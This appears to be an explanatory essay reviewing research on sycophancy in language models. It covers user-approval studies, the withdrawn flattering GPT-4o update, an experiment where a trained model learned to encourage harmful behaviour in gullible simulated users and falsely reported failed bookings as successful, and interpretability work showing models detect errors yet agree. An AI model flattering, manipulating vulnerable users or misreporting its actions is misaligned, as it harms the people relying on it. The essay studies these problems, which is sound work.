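It is also unclear how much of the effect came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants often read neutral replies as mild endorsement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built one by using a second model to remove validating language. Cheng and Lee also worked on this study. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot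 did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that the disapproving replies may account for a good part of the differences in the table.

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Throughout, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with real people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Ibrahim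 and colleagues think other people seemed less understanding compared with the chatbot.

Users may not have connected this downside with the chatbot, but it is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others or in their emotional well-being. A hedonist would so far find little to object to in these results.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. This group was no more likely than people who preferred the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They chose the sycophantic one because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Feeling understood may be good for people even when the advice is poor, so their approval wasn't simply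 a mistake. But a developer who recorded only their choice would not know whether they approved of the advice or of feeling understood.

### Accuracy and approval

The gap between liking an answer and being well served by it should be easier to measure where answers are right or wrong. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, under several sets of instructions. They first asked it factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing a different answer. The model ended with the correct answer 59.6% of the time without special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate.

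They then asked 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of these versions. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accurate version 3.66 for respectfulness on average, and the most sycophantic version 4.47. Participants were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other, so if the developer had chosen by these ratings, it would not have chosen the most reliable version.

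The participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual test, though, so they weren't knowingly choosing errors and may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its accuracy. They also didn't reward extra flattery, since the most sycophantic version scored about the same as the model without special instructions, which was already fairly agreeable.

Another 198 people used the models for feedback on emails, including one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Their final drafts were about equally good whichever model they used. The task may have been too easy for bad feedback to matter. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a sycophantic assistant did make it harder for people working on a technical problem to correct their misconceptions.

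### Ratings of real conversations

Participants in an experiment have little at stake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their own purposes, all from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition is closer to reflective preference than to an objective list of goods, because the standard is what the person values. A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers looked instead for conversations that could disempower someone. One language model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones,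 and another graded the rest.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user relies on Claude for moral judgement in general |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

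The researchers compared the grades with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. That is accurate enough for a rough picture, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. If moderate cases are included, the potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

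A few transcripts showed actual harm. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories Claude confirmed. Others had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then come back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

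In conversations where harm had visibly happened, the share of thumbs-up ratings was still above average if the user had come to hold a false belief, but well below average if the user had acted against their own values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. This makes sense if people withdraw their approval once they notice that something has gone wrong, since people who acquire a false belief usually don't notice. However, the contrast is partly due to how the researchers identified actions against a person's values, because one of the signs they used was that the person expressed regret.

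The comparison has other limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better one. Someone who asks for a script and gets a good one may have good reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an adviser is often harmless. So the ratings show that people tend to like a kind of conversation that sometimes harms them, which is weaker than showing that they like being harmed.

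A reward model doesn't necessarily favour the answers that users like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so the reward model neither amplified nor corrected the problem.

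Later figures from Anthropic suggest that sycophancy in Claude is concentrated in the same personal matters. Willison (2026) quotes the company's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that the rate for relationships halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, after it added training examples about giving guidance. How sycophantic a released model is therefore depends on what its developer does as well as on what users like.

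### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company normally trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

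Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. It also did well on the company's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' vague doubts, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

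The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

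This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it calls its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery stopped, and it published no measure of harm to users. The episode is good evidence for the narrower claim that a company can run the usual tests of approval, get favourable results, and decide a few days later that it has released something bad for the people who liked it.

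Not all users liked the change, either, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. The A/B tests reported averages, which can hide a minority who dislike a change. People may also tire of praise only once they see that everything they write receives it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT. Some users complained that they could no longer trust its evaluations, while others said its support had helped them through difficult times.

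### Singling out the users who can be exploited

The faulty update was easy to notice because it flattered nearly everyone. Some months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval could produce a problem that is harder to notice. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, in four settings.

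| Setting | The user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Say that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
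| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme it is |

All the users were simulated. Another copy of the same small model played them and rated the answers, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did the rating. In each round of training, the model talked to many users, and each conversation got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then adjusted the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and used the adjusted model in the next round. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds, although the model had given hardly any at the start outside the advice setting.

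In these first tests, all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit. That is plausible for bookings, since no user can see that the tool has failed, but much less so for therapy, where many people would be angry with a chatbot that encouraged them to relapse. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Most had background descriptions suggesting that they were independent, and they gave harmful encouragement bad ratings. The rest seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they gave such encouragement good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were of the second kind, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

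A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose 98 out of 100 users give sober advice a thumbs-up 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other two give sober advice a thumbs-up 20% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from the 98 | Thumbs-up from the 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sober advice | 78.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 |
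| Encourages everyone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Encourages only the 2 | 78.4 | 1.8 | 80.2 |

A model that couldn't tell the users apart would do best to give everyone sober advice. Targeting pays only if the model can predict individual reactions well. If it thinks that a user is exploitable with probability x, then

expected approval of sober advice = 0.8 − 0.6x

expected approval of encouragement = 0.1 + 0.8x

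Encouragement scores higher when x, the probability that the user is exploitable, is more than one half. Only one user in 50 is exploitable, so a clue must be more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among the rest to raise x above that threshold. The background descriptions supplied such clues, and the result held even when they didn't say outright that a user was gullible.

The calculation doesn't include the users' interests. The same figures could describe two nervous students who learn better from encouragement than from blunt criticism, and then a model that singled them out would be a good teacher. Knowing who will react well to what is useful both for serving people and for exploiting them. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for fitting models to individual users, acknowledges that a model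 that understands someone's biases and vulnerabilities is better able to manipulate that person.

Targeting also raises total approval by less than 2% in this example, so an A/B test would show only a slight improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect targeting in the model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% exploitable users, which scored about the same as before training.

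Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting it only replaced one harmful behaviour with another. The model stopped reporting that bookings had succeeded and instead suggested that the user might not want to travel after all.

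A model trained with 10% exploitable users also wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A model can therefore write about someone's well-being while approval determines what it advises. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so we can't conclude that it had any view about the user's good.

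### How far the simulation applies to real users

The researchers built the feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues argue that the number hardly matters, because the model learned to target users who rewarded harmful answers even when they were only 2% of the total. For that to happen with real users, the model would have to recognise the 2% from what they write, and they would have to reward harmful answers as consistently as the simulated users did. Real users are likely to be harder to identify and less consistent in their ratings, and most rate very few of their conversations. The researchers themselves call the advice setting unrealistic.

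Model size is less of a worry, because training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models. The largest of these has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 8 billion for the Llama model. Those are still small by current standards, and a more capable model might find subtler ways to please people or be harder to train out of its good habits.

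Other evidence supports the finding that training on people's approval can lead models to serve them badly, but gives less support to the finding that models learn to pick out the people who are easiest to manipulate. Williams and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues, working at the same time, found that training on feedback from real people could make models better at convincing those people of wrong answers. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o and the ratings of Claude also suggest that real thumbs-up data sometimes favour answers that serve people badly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India, which measured how often models used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. These experiments tested whether models can manipulate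 real people, but not whether training on approval teaches models to pick out the most easily manipulated.

None of this shows a released chatbot doing what the simulated one did. OpenAI says that memory of past conversations, which could supply the necessary clues, sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a general effect. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with vulnerable users were more likely to be potentially disempowering. This could mean that Claude targets these users, or that it treats everyone alike and people in a crisis more often ask it to confirm their fears or make their decisions. To find out which, researchers would have to give a model the same request from users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem, and compare the answers before and after training on real ratings.

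## Which stage of training makes language models sycophantic?

A language model could learn to agree with people at any stage of its training. The text it first learns to predict is full of agreement, since people often talk to others who share their views. The example answers used to turn it into an assistant may be so polite that they never correct anyone. Feedback may then reward it for telling people what they want to hear. If sycophancy comes from the original text, learning to predict people is enough to produce it. But if optimising for approval at the feedback stage causes it, a developer might avoid it by rewarding something else.

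### Early evidence

In an early test at Anthropic, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), researchers showed models a short user biography that included an opinion, then a question on the same subject with two possible answers. A model that ignored the biography would pick the answer that matched the user's opinion about half the time. Large models picked it much more often, at about the same rate before and after reinforcement learning from feedback. Perez and colleagues suggested that the models had learned this from online discussions between like-minded people.

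The blogger nostalgebraist found the result strange, because the transcript gives a base model no evidence that the assistant shares the user's views. In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user 56.7% of the time, and its successor davinci-002 did so 52.6% of the time. Two models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions were clearly sycophantic.

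*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that both model size and training on example answers increased sycophancy in Google's PaLM models. Among the base models, agreement with the user's opinion rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Training on example answers, with no human ratings, raised it by an average of 26.0% in the smallest model. Wei and colleagues suspected that the examples had taught the models to follow instructions but not to distinguish them from opinions.

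*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the best early evidence that human feedback contributes to sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's raters had compared, and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted which answer the raters had chosen. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

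Sharma and colleagues then studied the effects of optimising for such preferences, using the reward model that had helped to train Claude 2. When they generated up to 32 answers to a question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But during its actual reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the researchers concluded that earlier training had probably contributed too.

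### How feedback can amplify agreement

These mixed results make more sense given the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper starts from the same idealised formula that explained why post-trained models overestimate how forgiving people are. It can be written with an optimisation strength, k, which is higher when training penalises drift from the starting model less:

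new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

Suppose the runner says she thinks her knee will hold on Sunday. The starting model agrees with her half the time and corrects her the other half, and the reward model gives agreement 0.2 more than correction. If k is 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

exp(5 × 0.2) = e ≈ 2.72

The odds of the model agreeing have risen from 1:1 to 2.72:1, so it agrees 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 73% of the time. A lead of 0.2 means that raters would prefer the agreeing answer in only about 55% of comparisons. Optimisation has turned raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model, and more optimisation strengthens that tendency further.

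| Optimisation strength, k | Agreement, starting from 50% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

The last column shows that feedback barely increases agreement in a model that almost never agrees with a mistake, unless the optimisation is very strong. By the same formula, if correction scored 0.2 higher than agreement, an optimisation strength of 5 would reduce agreement from 50% to 27%.

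Real rewards vary from answer to answer, and that can reverse the result. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.1, while 99% of agreeing answers get 0 and the other 1% are so charming that they get 2. Corrections then have the higher average reward, and training at a strength of 1 slightly reduces agreement. At a strength of 5, training favours the charming answers so heavily that the model agrees more than 99% of the time. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect training to reduce agreement.

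Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback will be more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as happens with a chatbot's thumbs-up button. They didn't test this, but they did test whether public reward models favour agreement. They took many questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

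So feedback can amplify sycophancy, but it would have reduced sycophancy on most of these questions. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and it doesn't explain where the starting model's tendency to agree came from. Finding that out requires measurements at each stage of training.

### Testing models stage by stage

Most companies release only the finished model, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studies three families of small models whose developers also published versions from earlier stages of training. Each version takes three tests. The factual test measures how often a model that answered a maths or medical question correctly switches to a wrong answer when a user insists on one. The opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' questions. The advice test measures how often the model validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance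 or accepts a doubtful premise.

The scores in the table are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. Preference training adjusts these models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

| Test and model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Facts, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
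| Facts, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the score after training on example answers was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final round of training on problems with checkable answers.

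The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of the preference stage, because a model that ignored the user would still score 50 on the opinion test. If we count only the points above 50, Tülu 3 had still reached most of its eventual score before preference training (34.8 of 42.0 points, or 83%).

The clearest jump is on the advice test, where the three base models validated people in 22–30% of answers, compared with 19% for human advisers. After training on example answers, the models did so 65–84% of the time. Many of the base models' answers were incoherent, and leaving those out raises their overall advice scores by 10–16 points, so the comparison with human advisers is rough. But that effect is much too small to explain the increase after training. These models didn't learn to validate people this often by imitating how people in general give advice.

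Yang and colleagues also scored the training data for sycophancy, using a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies agreement. Example answers and preference data scored about the same on average in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so the preference data also favoured agreement, but the models had already learned most of this tendency to agree before preference training.

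### Deferring and giving way

In October, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) had reached a different conclusion about base models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They argue that researchers have been using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, as when a user writes "I think the answer is B" above a question. The other is capitulation, or dropping an answer already given because the user objects.

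They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter. This let them separate how far a claim moved a model from how firmly the model had held its answer. Suppose a claim adds 2 to the log-odds of a wrong answer. A model that had favoured the right answer by 1 will switch, and a model that had favoured it by 4 won't, although the claim influenced both equally. Post-training made models favour their answers between 2 and 20 times more strongly, mostly with little gain in accuracy. A finished model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model even if the user influences it just as much, and it will also be harder to talk out of its mistakes.

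Every base model showed deference, with a professor's claim influencing it more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between sources or wordings, and checked whether the claim that had more influence on each base model also had more influence on its released descendant. It did in 196 of 200 cases.

Much of this has little to do with pleasing anyone. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" mentions B without endorsing it, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In ordinary documents, an answer that was just mentioned is more likely to come up again, and is more likely to be right if a professor gave it. A good predictor of text should use both facts.

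Capitulation, by contrast, was more common in every post-trained version than in its base model at the same level of certainty. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. With one exception, they gave up at most 20% of their correct answers, even on the questions where they were least certain. The released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

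Sycophancy also appeared before preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example answers was the most sycophantic, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, sycophancy increased at every stage.

### Why the base models seem to disagree

Base models abandoned correct answers after 59–78% of rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' factual test, more often than the finished models did, but they mostly stood firm in Yao and colleagues' conversations. Differences between the tests explain much of this discrepancy.

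In Yang and colleagues' study, the user always names a wrong answer, sometimes backing it with a claim of expertise or an invented journal article. In half of the cases, the wrong answer comes before the question, in a note such as "The answer to the following question is [wrong answer]." By Yao and colleagues' definitions, this tests deference, which both studies find in base models. The bare objection in Yao and colleagues' study names no alternative answer, so it gives the model no claim to defer to. When their user did name an alternative in the second message, Llama 3.1's base model switched to it about half the time.

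The prompt format matters too. When the rebuttal comes after the answer, Yang and colleagues' prompt for base models ends with "Revised Answer:". A reader would expect the text after that heading to differ from the original answer, and a model trained to predict documents should predict the same. The high score may therefore partly measure how well base models use headings. Yao and colleagues asked only for a letter in their prompts, but had to leave out one base model because it stopped answering with letters.

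Some findings still conflict. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which base models with 3–4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers after a challenge that gave no reasons, and another in which the tendency to give in grew mainly during preference training. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, and none of the studies they reviewed tested whether people found the answers sycophantic.

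But both stage-by-stage studies find that a large part of the sycophancy appears when models are trained on example answers. This training is still prediction, but of what an assistant would write. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, generated a sizable share of the examples for these small models. Approval may therefore have shaped the small models indirectly, through the answers they imitated, which makes the effects of imitation and approval harder to separate.

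The earlier PaLM result is some evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Google's example set dates from 2022, before developers commonly used chatbots to write such answers, and training on it still made the models agree more with users' opinions. To settle the question, somebody would have to train one copy of a base model on examples written only by people and another copy on examples written by a chatbot, then compare the two.

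### What preference data reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked more closely at the feedback itself. Because agreement is often correct, they had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On a test set of 299 answers, the model's judgement of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

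They applied this to three collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had analysed. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

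| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and many come from cases where agreement was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't simply like being agreed with. But voters on Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships, the subjects on which real users seem to get flattering advice most often. The voters' preference for agreement was also stronger when more was at stake for the user. They were judging answers to their own questions, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, although the collections differ in many other ways.

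A small gap can still matter if training amplifies it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, more than the 55% that was enough in the runner example. Whether training would amplify this gap depends on whether the reward model learned to prefer agreement in general or only agreement with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these collections, so they couldn't test this.

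They trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters on feedback from another language model, which scored answers against a written rubric. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also wrote an opposite rubric for each value, and trained one model on each rubric.

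After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had grown from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95. The researchers chose these values because they expected them to cause problems, and 20 values picked at random produced gaps in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who describes kindness carelessly can cause sycophancy even if no human rater prefers it.

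Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 fully trained models a message containing a doubtful claim, sometimes preceded by a paragraph describing the user. A correct description raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, the largest effect in the study, without any further training. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference.

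A profile helps a model predict what a user would like to hear, and these models used it at least partly for that. The users were fictional, and the researchers wrote the messages to draw agreement from the models, so the figures don't measure how often a chatbot with a memory misleads real people.

### From small models to frontier ones

The stage-by-stage evidence comes mainly from models with 3–8 billion parameters, because their developers published the intermediate versions. It shows that a model can be thoroughly sycophantic before its own preference training starts, but not how much preference training adds to sycophancy in a frontier model. The developer of a frontier model may use far more feedback and optimise much harder for it, which would mean a higher k in the formula. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' ratings for its flattering version of GPT-4o, and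 the small-model results are consistent with that.

A model's size alone may matter less than how it is trained. Yao and colleagues repeated their tests of how claims in the prompt influence models, using models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models were influenced about as much as the smaller ones. But these tests used only single-letter answers, so they don't cover models that reason at length before answering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including several large commercial ones, on the same messages, and the rate of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. This wide range suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how sycophantic their models are, whichever stage of training the problem starts in.

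## Can a model know better and still say what pleases the user?

When a chatbot tells the runner that her knee will probably hold, it may have missed the danger because its internal numbers are the same for an injured knee as for a sound one. Or the numbers may differ, and the model may give her the answer she hopes for anyway. More medical knowledge would help only in the first case, since in the second the model already has the information. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell the two cases apart, because the answer is the same in both.

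### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers are called activations. Researchers train probes, like those used on the network that predicted orbits, to read some property from them. In the most common kind,

probability of the property = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

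Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as replies that gave in to the user and replies that didn't, and choose w and b to fit the labels.

Steering changes the activations while the model is writing, by adding a multiple of some direction to them:

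new h = h + α × direction

The direction may be the probe's own weights, or the difference between the average activations in two sets of examples.

Suppose a model had only two activations, 3 and 1, and a probe for flattery had weights of 1 and −2, with b = 0. The weighted sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the probe gives a 73% chance of flattery. Steering along the probe's weights with α = −1 changes the activations to 2 and 3. The sum is now 2 − 6 = −4, and the chance falls to 2%. Steering along a probe's weights always changes the probe's reading, but it changes the model's answer only if later layers use that direction.

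A successful probe doesn't by itself show that a model represents a property, because the state it finds may not affect the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were valid. It answered yes all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on its activations was right in 89.8% of the same cases, which means the model had computed most of what it needed but didn't use it in its answers.

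Probes can also be accurate but give researchers little control. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked two small models factual questions and then expressed doubt about the answers. They trained probes to distinguish replies that abandoned a correct answer from those that kept it, using three parts of the model: the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to), the MLPs (which process each token separately) and the attention heads (which carry information between tokens). In Gemma 3, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best MLP probe 97.3%. The table shows how often the models were right after the user's objection, with and without steering.

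| What the researchers steered | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Attention heads, along the probes' directions | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Residual stream, along the probe's direction | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| MLPs, along the probe's direction | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| MLPs, in a random direction | 45.1% | 42.0% |

Only steering the attention heads helped much. For the MLPs, the probe's direction did worse than a random one.

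### Correct answers that don't reach the user

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions along with a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. They agreed more often when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else, so the effect doesn't come only from mentioning an answer.

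The researchers used the logit lens to see where the agreement arose. This method applies the model's final step to the activations after each layer, to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. The correct answer pulled ahead in the middle layers when the prompt left out the user's opinion, but when the prompt included it, the user's answer pulled ahead instead and was dominant by about layer 19.

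Wang and colleagues found that when the user had given an opinion, the model never formed a strong preference for the right answer. This is more like hearing a friend shout a wrong answer before you have had time to think than like working out the answer and keeping quiet. The paper's title, by contrast, suggests that the model reaches the right answer and then drops it.

They also copied activations from runs without the opinion into runs with it, which substantially reduced agreement. In Llama, however, they did this at layer 32, the last layer. Activations there nearly determine the answer, so replacing them would be expected to change it.

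*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models detect the user's mistake. In each of 12 open models, Pandey ranked the attention heads twice, once by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and once by how much it differed between users who offered a right answer and users who offered a wrong one. Mostly the same heads came top in both rankings. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance among the model's 208 heads.

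When Pandey then silenced the shared heads, the rate at which Gemma 2 2B agreed with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model evidently had other ways to judge a statement, but it relied on these heads to disagree with users who were wrong. The test is less informative for Qwen3-8B because its accuracy was 50% both before and after, about what guessing would achieve.

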